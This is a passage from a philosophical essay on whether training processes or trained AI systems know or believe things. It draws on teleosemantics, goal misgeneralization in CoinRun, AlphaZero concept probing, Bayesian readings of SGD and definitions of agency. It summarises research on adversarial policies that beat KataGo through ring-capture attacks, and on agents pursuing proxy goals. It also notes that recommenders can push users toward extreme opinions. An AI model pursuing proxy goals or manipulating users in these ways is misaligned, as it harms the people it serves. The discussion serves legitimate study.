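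Fodor and Dennett argued directly in 2007 about spandrels, the tapering spaces that appear between arches whether or not anyone wants them. Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Dennett on Adaptationism* (2007) reprints their letters. Dennett said that the idea of a spandrel makes sense only if there was selection for the arches. Fodor replied that arches have an architect, and that his question was about cases with no architect. Dennett's general position does answer this, but it has a serious drawback, because it also makes Granny's aims a matter of interpretation. Sober's reply works without any concession about Granny.

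The causal reply, though, doesn't yet settle what the state in the frog's brain is about, because two different facts about causes are relevant. There was selection for catching food, since flies nourished the frogs and the flies' darkness didn't. But the tongue shoots out because something is small, dark and moving, and it would do the same for a pellet.

### Millikan and the history of a signal

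Ruth Millikan answers that the history of selection fixes what such states are about. Philosophers call this kind of theory teleosemantics. It starts from the idea that a heart is for pumping because the pumping of earlier hearts explains why there are still hearts. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, which is why we can say that it has failed. Millikan treats the frog's signal the same way. Past signals of this type helped frogs when there was food where the tongue landed. So the signal means something like "food there", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

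On this account, selection gives the frog's state its content without representing food or anything else, much as the law can make a couple married without itself being married. This is probably the clearest way to describe what evolution contributes to a frog's knowledge. Selection also provides a standard by which the frog's state can be wrong. Hofweber and colleagues thought a language model's internal states might lack such a standard.

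Millikan and Dennett both think selection is essential for understanding minds, and in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021) Millikan tries to work out why they still disagree. Dennett treats the intentional stance as more basic than the design stance, which predicts a thing's behavior by assuming it will do what it is for, so he thinks there is always some freedom in how we interpret nature's purposes. Millikan reverses the order and begins with what things are for. In a passage quoted by Nanay (2006), Dennett even holds that human thoughts derive their meaning from Mother Nature as a robot's states derive theirs from us. Millikan thinks the meaning doesn't have to come from an earlier mind, even figuratively.

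Sober's causal reading helps Millikan answer the charge of circularity because it explains "selection for" without mentioning thoughts, but it doesn't settle which part of the causal history determines a signal's content. Karen Neander, who also bases content on selection, thinks the frog's signal is about small dark moving things, because that is what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. On that view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly and is unlucky that the pellet isn't food. Millikan instead bases the content on what made the signal useful to the rest of the frog. The causal history includes both what triggers the signal and what made it useful, so choosing between them requires an argument on other grounds.

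The account also implies that if an exact duplicate of a frog came together by chance, its signals would mean nothing because they would have no history, even though it would catch flies as well as the original. Millikan accepts this, but it will seem strange to anyone who thinks that knowing depends on what a thing can do now.

### The coin at the end of the level

Fodor remarks in a note that what selection is for "is a lot like" what reinforcement is for. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts its parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. Researchers can train a program in situations where two possible goals always coincide and then test it where they differ, which nobody can do with the frog's ancestors.

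Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game with many computer-generated levels, in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. The agent was rewarded only for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so reaching the end always meant reaching the coin. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was no longer any reward.

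The training selected for touching the coin, because the reward depended on nothing else. Running to the end was how the agent got to the coin, not a side effect like the thumping of a heart, so by Sober's definition the training selected for that too. But the rewards couldn't favour an agent that would follow a moved coin over one that wouldn't, since the two would have earned the same in every training level. Fodor was right about this much, but the limit follows from the training levels and doesn't show that selection can never separate two traits.

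CoinRun also casts doubt on the importance of Granny's aims. The selection in this case did involve minds, and the people who wrote the reward rule could tell a coin from the end of a level. But this made no difference to the agents, because those people's aims affected training only through the rewards. Similarly, as long as price and roots go together, Granny will get the same zinnias whichever she cares about. Her aims do determine what we say she was selecting for, and what she would do next year if the market changed.

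When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents became much less likely to run past it. In those levels an agent that just ran to the end could miss the reward, so training could now favour going for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, built an agent that learned to go for the moved coin with no new information about rewards. The old rewards fit both reaching the coin and reaching the end, so the push towards the coin must have come from how they designed the agent.

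When the rewards don't decide between two goals, something else must determine which one an agent learns. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They tended to choose the gem, which suggests that they had learned the colour and not the shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports on over 1,000 agents trained on a simplified version of this test. It found that the agents detected the goal through a particular colour channel of the image. An agent's preferred goal could change when the researchers repeated the training with only the random seed changed, the number that determines the program's chance choices.

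This is awkward for the idea that the training "knows" what it is rewarding, because the reason for the reward was the same in every run and the agents still came out different. It is also awkward for teleosemantics. On a view like Millikan's, whatever state makes the CoinRun agent run right would mean something like "coin this way", because running right was rewarded for leading to the coin. An agent that runs past the coin would then be mistaken about where the coin is. On a view like Neander's, the state might mean only "the end is this way", and the agent would be correct. Neither reading would have helped anyone predict what the agent would do, since the history of rewards alone gave as much reason to expect it to follow the coin as to expect it to run right.

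Looking inside an agent helps show what it represents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) examines a network trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Eleven channels in the network tracked where the cheese was, and by changing the activity in them, the researchers could partly steer the agent towards a place they chose. So this network, unlike the cuckoo chick, seems to represent the thing that explains its training, even when it heads for the empty corner.

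## AlphaZero: what the network holds and what search and self-play add

The maze network chooses its moves on its own, whereas DeepMind's programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero combine a network with a search that tries out possible continuations. Both programs learned by playing against themselves, without using human games. AlphaGo Zero plays only Go, while AlphaZero uses nearly the same method for chess, Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher", which sounds impossible if a teacher must know something the pupil doesn't.

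### One turn of the loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learns. Its network takes a board position s and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The parameters θ start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. By the end of training, the parameters reflect millions of games, and the outputs are sensible even for positions that never came up in those games. But the network produces these outputs without playing out any replies.

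The search does that. In training it runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and each simulation follows one line of moves and replies from the current position. At every point it takes the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of earlier simulations that took it, Q(a) is the average value they found, and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result goes into the averages for every move on the way there.

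Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6, move B 0.1 and every other move less. With c = 1, the first simulations all start with A. If their average value is 0.25, then after 16 of them A scores 0.25 + 0.6 × 4/17, or 0.39. B has no average yet and scores 0.1 × 4, or 0.40, so the next simulation tries B. If B turns out to capture a large group of stones a few moves later, its average rises and most of the remaining simulations start with B. Say 1,200 of the 1,600 end up on B and 300 on A. Early in a training game, the search's recommendation π is each move's share of the simulations, so B gets 0.75 and A about 0.19.

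The search tree now records that B wins the group, which neither the network nor the rules code contained in any usable form. Finding this required both the rules code, which supplied the board after each move, and the network, which selected which of the many possible continuations to examine. But the program discards the tree as the game moves on.

When a game runs to its end, the rules settle the winner z, and this verdict owes nothing to the network's estimates. (The program resigns games that look lost, but DeepMind turned resignation off in 10% of games, to keep the share of winnable games among the resigned ones below 5%.) The training system stores the 500,000 most recent games and draws random positions from them, each with its π and z. Gradient descent then reduces the loss

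$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

whose last term keeps the parameters small. The network computes a raw score for each move before turning the scores into probabilities, and the slope of the middle term with respect to that score is p − π. This has the same form as the spam filter's p − y, with the search's recommendation in place of a person's label. For B it is 0.1 − 0.75 = −0.65, so the update makes B more likely. Since the same parameters serve every position, it also changes the network's output for similar positions that the search never examined.

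Every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's newest network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and it replaces that network in self-play only if it wins more than 55% of them. The match adds information about which network is stronger. AlphaZero skips the match and always uses the newest network.

AlphaGo Zero can be its own teacher because the network by itself is trained on what it produces with the help of the search and the rules.

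### The network without the search

Silver and colleagues compared the network's strength with and without search. They trained a larger version for 40 days, over 29 million games against itself. With five seconds per move to search, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. When it simply played the move the network rated most probable, its rating was 3,055. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. If the usual formula holds over so wide a gap, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. The network alone was still a strong player, rated close to AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015 using its own search on 176 graphics processors.

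The missing 2,130 points come from the search and the network together. The program had the same search and the same rules on the first day of training, but its network was random then, and it played at random too. At least if knowing how to play means being able to win, that knowledge belongs to the network and the search combined.

Whether the pair also knows *that* B is the right move depends on when we ask. Someone who can multiply doesn't already know what 17 × 24 is, but will know in a moment. Similarly, the program's state favoured A before the search and B afterwards, so it seems best to say that the program found out during its turn. If having everything needed to work out an answer counted as already knowing it, a child who had just learned the rules of Go would know the best opening move.

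The search produces the training targets and also helps the finished program choose its moves, so the line between training system and trained model is less clear than it was for the spam filter. Training gradually moves some of what the search finds into the network, where it's available without searching.

### Chess concepts inside the network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed this transfer through a run of a million training steps. They collected positions from human games and computed the values of many human chess concepts for each. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others came from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions. For every layer of many saved copies of the network, the researchers then trained linear probes, which try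 to predict a concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's activations. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. As controls, they also trained probes on the board input alone, on an untrained network and with random labels.

Many of the probes did badly until about step 32,000 and then improved fast. The network's value estimate came to depend first on material (which pieces each side has left), mostly between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and later on king safety and threats. The network adopted standard opening moves between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between saved copies before seeing the other results. He judged that the copy from step 16,000 had only a crude understanding of material. The copy from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games.

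The probes also showed that the network can look one move ahead without the search, since they could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. And where the probe for Stockfish's overall score erred most in White's favour, Black's queen could always be captured in the middle of an exchange. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this is because the two engines search differently. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search follows exchanges further, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway, so its network has to evaluate the unfinished exchange. If so, an engine may know something that its evaluation leaves out, because another part of the engine supplies it.

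Separate AlphaZero training runs sometimes favoured different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black's two main third moves are a knight move called the Berlin defence and a one-square pawn move. Strong players now consider them about equally good. Two of four runs ended with roughly 90% of the probability on the Berlin defence, and the other two with over 85% on the pawn move. If the training process knew which was better, all four runs should have favoured the same move. Someone can learn by comparing the four networks that the choice probably doesn't matter much, but no single network contains that information.

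A probe shows that information is easy to extract from the network, which is weaker than showing that the network uses it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the work, acknowledges that a probe may have found something that only correlates with the concept, and that it is "philosophically tricky" to say when a network really computes a concept.

Their results do help with a puzzle about information. The rules of chess already determine who would win from every position with perfect play. By the standard measure of information, AlphaZero therefore had nothing to learn, because the rules code contained it all from the start. McGrath and colleagues use a measure that counts only what an observer with limited means can extract, in this case one who can only take weighted sums. A fixed computation can't create information, but it can make information easier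 to extract. By this measure AlphaZero learned a great deal, so working out an answer may be learning even when the answer follows from what the system already has.

Human concepts don't account for everything in such networks. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers.

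### Teaching the grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position the search provides a line of play that it favours and others that it rejects. The researchers then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

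$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every depth t. Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations along the favoured line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. (For a concept that a plan avoids, the inequality runs the other way.) The method needs both halves of AlphaZero, because the vector describes the network's activations but only the search can say which lines to contrast.

The researchers kept a concept vector only if they could teach the concept to an earlier copy of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because activations from human games explained them too well. After only 50 passes through a small set of examples of a remaining concept, the earlier copy did as well on new examples as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

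Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, each first attempted puzzles built around three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their individual scores rose from none of 12 to five of 12, from four to seven of 12, from three to five of 12, and from six of 16 to seven of 15. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 after. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

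In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

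The scores are encouraging but not conclusive. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's, so the players may have improved because they had learned to expect strange moves. A second group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games could have tested this, but there are few world champions to recruit.

Even if the grandmasters learned real concepts from AlphaZero, that doesn't show AlphaZero knew them, since people also learn from fossils. The better evidence is that AlphaZero uses these patterns to choose good moves, which a fossil doesn't do. All of this evidence came from the finished network and its search, long after self-play had ended.

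### The rings that KataGo misjudged

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mostly by self-play, in the style of AlphaZero, and it plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The second program learned to make KataGo build a group of stones that closes into a ring, then surround and capture it. KataGo lost even when it ran up to ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

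KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker then beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move. The developers added positions from that attack too, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Both rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the extra training probably helped. But the researchers note that a human would find the rings easy to handle.

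Self-play had failed to teach the network when a ring is in danger. The rules settle this, since anyone who plays on will see the stones captured. But the search relies on the network to choose which lines to explore and to judge the positions they lead to. If the network rates the ring as safe, millions of simulations can explore the wrong lines. The stored games can't have helped much either, because both sides in self-play use the same network. If it misses the danger, neither side is likely to attack the ring. A match between the old and new networks has the same flaw.

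So the knowledge was missing from the network, the search, the stored games and the matches. It was also missing from the bare update rule, which contains nothing about Go. In this case, then, we can't say that the training process knew better than its product. Since the trick worked on several programs, the fault probably lies in something they share, such as learning from self-play, rather than in one unlucky run.

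It is less clear that KataGo's estimate was false. Training fits v to the results of games that KataGo plays against itself. If neither side in those games ever attacks a ring, "the side with the ring will win" may be a quite accurate forecast of self-play but badly wrong about a game against someone who does attack. Before the attackers appeared, the games gave little reason to read v as a forecast of self-play rather than of games in general, or vice versa, much as the CoinRun rewards didn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

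### Discoveries that people can read

AlphaZero's discoveries are hard to extract because they end up in the network's parameters. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, also improves by proposing and testing, but it keeps what it finds as computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this loop. A language model modifies some of the better programs found so far, and a separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs and scores each new version. People supply the evaluator and the first program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked programs that work correctly go back into the database used for the next round.

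This resembles selection on the rose bush, with two differences. The language model was trained on a great deal of code, so its changes aren't blind, and it supplies the new designs that the match with Bayes' rule left unexplained. The database also keeps each program's score, whereas nothing on the rose bush recorded how well the green aphids had done. But *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that when the database is full, the system ranks the programs by measures such as score and diversity, and deletes some of them.

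An engineer can copy the best program out of the database, check it line by line and use it without the language model or the evaluator. The program is therefore a better candidate for holding the discovery than anything in the loop that made it, for much the same reason that Popper's logarithms are in the book. But people don't always understand a program they can read. A strange constant may raise the score for a reason that appears nowhere in the code, which leaves the engineer in the same position as the one who found a large weight on badly formatted dates. *ThetaEvolve* is somewhat closer to AlphaZero because its language model keeps learning during the run, so some of what the run discovers goes into the model's parameters, where nobody can simply read it.

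## A gradient-descent run under formal tests for belief

Two people can watch the same KataGo games and disagree about what the program knew because they apply different loose standards. Some researchers have tried to write standards precise enough to check by calculation. One concerns whether a system's states can stand for beliefs, and another concerns whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Gradient descent in its simplest form is a good case for trying both.

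### States that stand for beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, define a machine as anything whose state changes, perhaps partly at random, when an input arrives. An interpretation map assigns each of the machine's states a belief, which is a probability distribution over something the machine can't observe directly, such as the true temperature of a room. The map comes with a model φ, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis.

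The map is acceptable only if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives the input s and moves to state y′. Someone who held the belief assigned to y and then observed s should end up with exactly the belief assigned to y′:

$$\psi_{y'}(h) = \frac{\psi_y(h)\,\phi(s \mid h)}{\sum_{k} \psi_y(k)\,\phi(s \mid k)}$$

Here ψ<sub>y</sub>(h) is the probability that the map gives to hypothesis h when the machine is in state y. If the equation holds for every state and every input, the interpretation is consistent. (An input that the current belief rules out completely may lead to any belief at all, since Bayes' rule has no answer for that case.)

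The condition does not depend on the actual room. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, stress that consistent beliefs needn't be correct, because a system can reason properly from a bad model of its surroundings. A system that passes this test may therefore have beliefs without knowing anything.

### An average of three readings

Suppose a program estimates a temperature from a noisy thermometer, which reads 4, then 6, then 8 degrees. The program stores an estimate m and a count n. When a reading x arrives, it adds one to n and then updates the estimate:

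$$m \leftarrow m + \frac{1}{n}(x - m)$$

This program does gradient descent. If the loss is ½(x − m)², its slope with respect to m is m − x, so the program moves m downhill with a step size of 1/n. The estimates are 4, 5 and 6, each the average of the readings so far.

For the interpretation, we assume that the true temperature is fixed, that each reading equals it plus random noise with a variance of 1, and that every temperature was equally plausible at the start. The map assigns the state (m, n) a bell curve centred on m with variance 1/n. We can check the last step. Before the third reading, the belief is centred on 5 with variance 1/2. Bayes' rule weights each source by one over its variance, so the old estimate gets a weight of 2 and the new reading, 8, gets a weight of 1. The new centre is (2 × 5 + 8)/3 = 6, and the new variance is 1/3. This is the belief the map assigns to the program's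 new state, (6, 3). The same calculation works for any readings, so the interpretation is consistent.

The belief depends on both the average and the count. The count is optimizer state, like the momentum total in the spam filter's training, so it belongs to the training system. If the program outputs only the number 6, its confidence is lost, just as the filter's weight doesn't record how many messages it was based on.

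We can also apply the test to the bare 6 after training has stopped. Its state stays the same whatever the thermometer reads next. But if readings depend on the true temperature, Bayes' rule leaves a belief unchanged by every possible reading only when the belief was already certain. So the frozen number does have a consistent interpretation, as complete certainty that the temperature is 6. The training system had a variance of 1/3, and its product, on the same model of the thermometer, can only have a variance of zero. (This applies to parameters that never change. A network that carries a memory from one input to the next has other states, which might pass the test in a less dogmatic way.)

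Engineers can keep a measure of confidence by using a method called Bayes by Backprop. It learns a centre and a spread for every weight in a network, then makes predictions by drawing several sets of weights and averaging the results. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this doubles the number of learnable parameters and makes training and use considerably slower.

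### What a constant step size assumes

Many training runs keep the step size constant for long stretches instead of shrinking it as 1/n. If our program starts at 4 and always uses a step size of 1/2, its estimates are 4, 5 and 6.5. The last reading counts for half of the final estimate and the other two for a quarter each. This weighting makes no sense for a fixed temperature, where an old reading is as good as a new one, so the earlier interpretation fails.

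Virgo and colleagues also allow the hidden quantity to change between inputs, which makes the task what statisticians call filtering. Suppose the temperature drifts between readings by a random amount with variance q. A belief that had variance v after one reading will have variance v + q just before the next. Bayes' rule then moves the centre a fraction (v + q)/(v + q + 1) of the way to the new reading, and because the noise has a variance of 1, the new variance equals the same fraction. For the step size to stay at α forever, v must equal α, and solving for the drift gives

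$$q = \frac{\alpha^2}{1 - \alpha}$$

A step size of 1/2 corresponds to a belief that the temperature drifts with variance 1/2 between readings. A step size of 0.1 gives a drift variance of about 0.011, so the typical change between readings is about a tenth of the thermometer's typical error. The program no longer needs a count, since its variance is always α.

Whoever chose 0.1 probably did so because it worked well, and may never have thought about drift. On this interpretation, though, the choice built an assumption about how fast the world changes into the program, which is a small exception to the rule that the bare optimizer contains nothing about its subject. The assumption may be wrong. If the room's temperature is really constant, the program with a constant step size will keep discarding good evidence. If the readings of 4, 6 and 8 came from a room that was steadily warming up,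 the averaging program's confidence would keep growing while its estimate fell further out of date.

### From averages to networks

A single bell curve fully describes the posterior for the temperature, but the posterior for a network with millions of weights has no such simple form. Researchers have mostly asked instead whether training produces each network about as often as a Bayesian would consider it probable.

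*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses training with a constant step size. The parameters move toward an optimum and then fluctuate around it, and over time their positions form a stable distribution. With the right settings, this distribution approximates the Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states that ordinary training would sample from a posterior if the noise from random batches of data were equally strong in every direction and the same at all parameter values. Real networks generally don't meet that condition.

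One remedy is to add suitable noise on purpose, which turns SGD into stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) shows that if the added noise has strength, or temperature, T, the trained networks come from a Bayesian posterior that assumes noise of variance T/2 in the data. The temperature, like the step size, is an optimizer setting that acts as an assumption about the world. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) derives a single theory that describes both Bayesian inference and training with added noise, and notes that the update differs from plain SGD only in the source of the noise. But that difference matters here, and the 2026 review of uncertainty methods describes this family of samplers as computationally demanding and sensitive to their settings.

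*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) provides the best evidence about ordinary training. The researchers repeatedly trained standard networks until they made no errors on the training data, and estimated how often SGD arrived at each function, meaning each way of turning inputs into outputs. These frequencies correlated closely with the functions' Bayesian posterior probabilities, although smaller differences remained that depended on the optimizer. The researchers conclude that SGD is not the main reason networks favour simple functions that generalise well. If so, most of that preference comes from the network's design, which people choose before training begins.

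The correlation means that if a function has a posterior probability of 0.3, about 300 of a thousand trained networks would end up with it. But a company that trains one network gets only one function, so the correlation, however good, doesn't give any one training run a belief. The aphid shares at least existed together on the rose bush, whereas most of the thousand runs never take place.

Added noise further restricts the interpretation map. Suppose the noise is strong enough to carry a machine from its present state to any other state in one step, whatever the input. Bayes' rule allows only one posterior for a given belief and input, so the map must assign that posterior to every state the machine might reach, which is all of them. Virgo and colleagues prove that such a machine, at least if it has a finite number of states, admits only trivial maps, in which every state stands for the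 same belief. Langevin training adds noise that could in principle carry the weights anywhere, so the argument seems to apply to it as well. The version of SGD that most plausibly samples from a posterior would then have no changing beliefs of its own. This is not a contradiction, because a process can sample from a distribution without having beliefs about it, as a fair die does.

On a real computer, the noise comes from a random number generator, whose internal state is part of the training system. Including that state makes the system deterministic and removes this obstacle. But to pass the test, the system would still have to do exact Bayesian updating, and Biehl and Virgo say that approximate inference is outside the test's scope. A real training run does approximate inference at best, so its failure is weaker evidence against belief than it might seem.

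### Why any system can pass

Passing or failing the test may mean little. Virgo and colleagues describe two machines that observe a coin. One keeps separate counts of heads and tails, and we can interpret it as having beliefs about the coin's bias, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The other keeps only the difference between the counts. It has a consistent interpretation if the coin must land heads either 75% or 25% of the time. Each head then triples the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail divides them by three, so a lead of two heads always means 90% confidence that it does.

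This second interpretation also fits the machine with separate counts, because its state also determines the difference between the counts. Suppose it has counted 60 heads and 58 tails. Under the original interpretation, it gives the next toss about a 51% chance of heads. Under the second, it is 90% sure that the coin is heads-heavy and gives the next toss a 70% chance of heads. Both interpretations are consistent. Virgo and colleagues accept that the machine's workings can't settle which one is right, though they leave open that its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might. That would make the content of its beliefs depend on where it came from, as in Millikan's theory of the frog.

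McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ignore a system's internals and try to explain its behaviour by ascribing to it a goal and a belief about which environment it is in. An ascription is permissible if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of reaching that goal in that environment. They prove that every system has at least one permissible ascription, and that every deterministic system has one for which its behaviour is the single best option.

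To construct this ascription, we imagine an environment in which any departure from what the system does would make success impossible. On this account, our spam filter blocks messages with bad dates because it believes that it will fail forever if it sorts even one message differently. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an ascription would ever be useful, but admit that their theory provides no way to rank it below a sensible one.

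Another surprising result of their framework is that sensible behaviour may fit a belief that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose an agent wants to succeed at least once. Its first move works 90% of the time, but it can't tell whether it has worked. If it has, action A would bring a second success, and if it hasn't, only action B can bring the first. The agent should choose B, as if it were certain that the first move had failed. An observer who didn't know the goal would probably ascribe the wrong belief to the agent.

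Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) show in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that any system that reliably keeps things within acceptable limits can be interpreted as having a model of its surroundings. This is true even of a doorstop, but a doorstop has only one state, so the belief we assign to it never changes. They contrast it with a detective, who rules out suspects as clues come in and whose beliefs therefore depend on what has happened. They also list the choices an observer must make, beginning with where to draw the boundary of the system. This choice matters a great deal for gradient descent. If we draw the boundary of our averaging program to include the count, we assign it a belief with a variance of 1/3, but if we leave the count out, we assign it certainty.

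The detective example suggests that, for an ascription to be worthwhile, different evidence should lead to states that stand for different beliefs. That isn't enough, because the spam filter's imaginary ultimatum could be made elaborate enough to meet this requirement. The ascription should also be much shorter than a list of everything the system does, and it should work for inputs nobody used in choosing it. The running average meets both requirements. Its map takes one line to state and correctly predicts how the program will respond to a thousandth reading. The ultimatum fails because you can't write it down until you know what the filter will do with every message.

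By this standard, describing a real training run as Bayesian is somewhat useful, though inexact. If you know that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities, you can predict something about a network before training it. That prediction doesn't depend on the training system having a belief at any step.

### Acting differently if the world were different

Orseau and colleagues count a system as an agent when a goal gives a compact description of its behaviour. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) later objected, in *Discovering Agents*, that a system with only two possible actions is already as simple to describe as it could be, and that the definition considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock might happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and "it is trying to stop the water" would describe its behaviour perfectly.

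Their own definition of an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it acts, if its actions influenced the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the ice is so bad that the mouse slips 75% of the time, trying to go right works only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will try to go left.

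The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can find out about it, so Kenton and colleagues distinguish between altering a single round, to which the mouse can't adapt, and altering the conditions across many rounds until its behaviour settles. They can also find out what the mouse wants. If the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

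Suppose a network steers a car and has only one parameter, a weight w. When the centre of the lane is d metres to the car's right, the network gives the command wd, and the car moves that many metres to the right. With w = 1, the car returns exactly to the centre. If a mechanic then reverses the steering, so that every command moves the car the wrong way, the frozen network will still give the same command for each d. A car half a metre off centre will be one metre off after the first correction and two metres off after the second. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the network is not an agent, even if it steered well before.

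If we retrain the network in the rewired car, the error after each correction is d(1 + w), and half the square of this error has a slope of d²(1 + w) with respect to the weight w. With d = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the first update lowers w from 1 to 0.8 and the second to 0.62. After 50 updates, w is about −0.99 and the car stays in its lane again. The system that contains the training has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions.

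Kenton and colleagues count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not the policy it produces once that policy's parameters are frozen. They treat a thermostat the same way. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. So they count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They think simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to their creation.

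The thermostat makes this inclusion look too generous. A plumber who cuts a rock to fit a pipe would have cut a larger one for a wider pipe, but it would be strange to call the plumber and the rock together an agent when the plumber does all the adapting. The steering example is better because nobody has to redesign anything, but the adaptation still depends on the training data as well as the update rule. Many steering networks learn from recordings of human drivers. Retraining one of those on the old recordings would give us the old network back, and it would still steer the rewired car the wrong way. To adapt, the training system has to collect new data from the rewired car.

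The parts of a training process may not all adapt in the same way. In an arrangement called actor-critic, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. If an action begins to have different effects, the critic's estimates must change, but the actor would change only if those estimates did. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore finds two agents with different goals. If you describe the same system in less detail, the procedure finds one agent that pursues reward. They warn that treating the critic as the only agent leads to the false conclusion that the system isn't trying to affect the world.

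How a system was made can also change what we should say about its aims. A video recommender might push people towards extreme opinions because that makes them easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may not help if engineers fitted the user model to past data about how people reacted to recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the predicted clicks would have been different, and so would the recommendations, which by their definition means the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way. You couldn't find this out from the recommender alone, since two identical copies could have had user models with different origins.

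None of this makes the training system a knower. After the mechanic swaps the connections, nothing in the training system reflects the change until the car moves the wrong way. An agent in this sense is something that would find out about such a change, but it need not have done so yet.

### Whose causal model?

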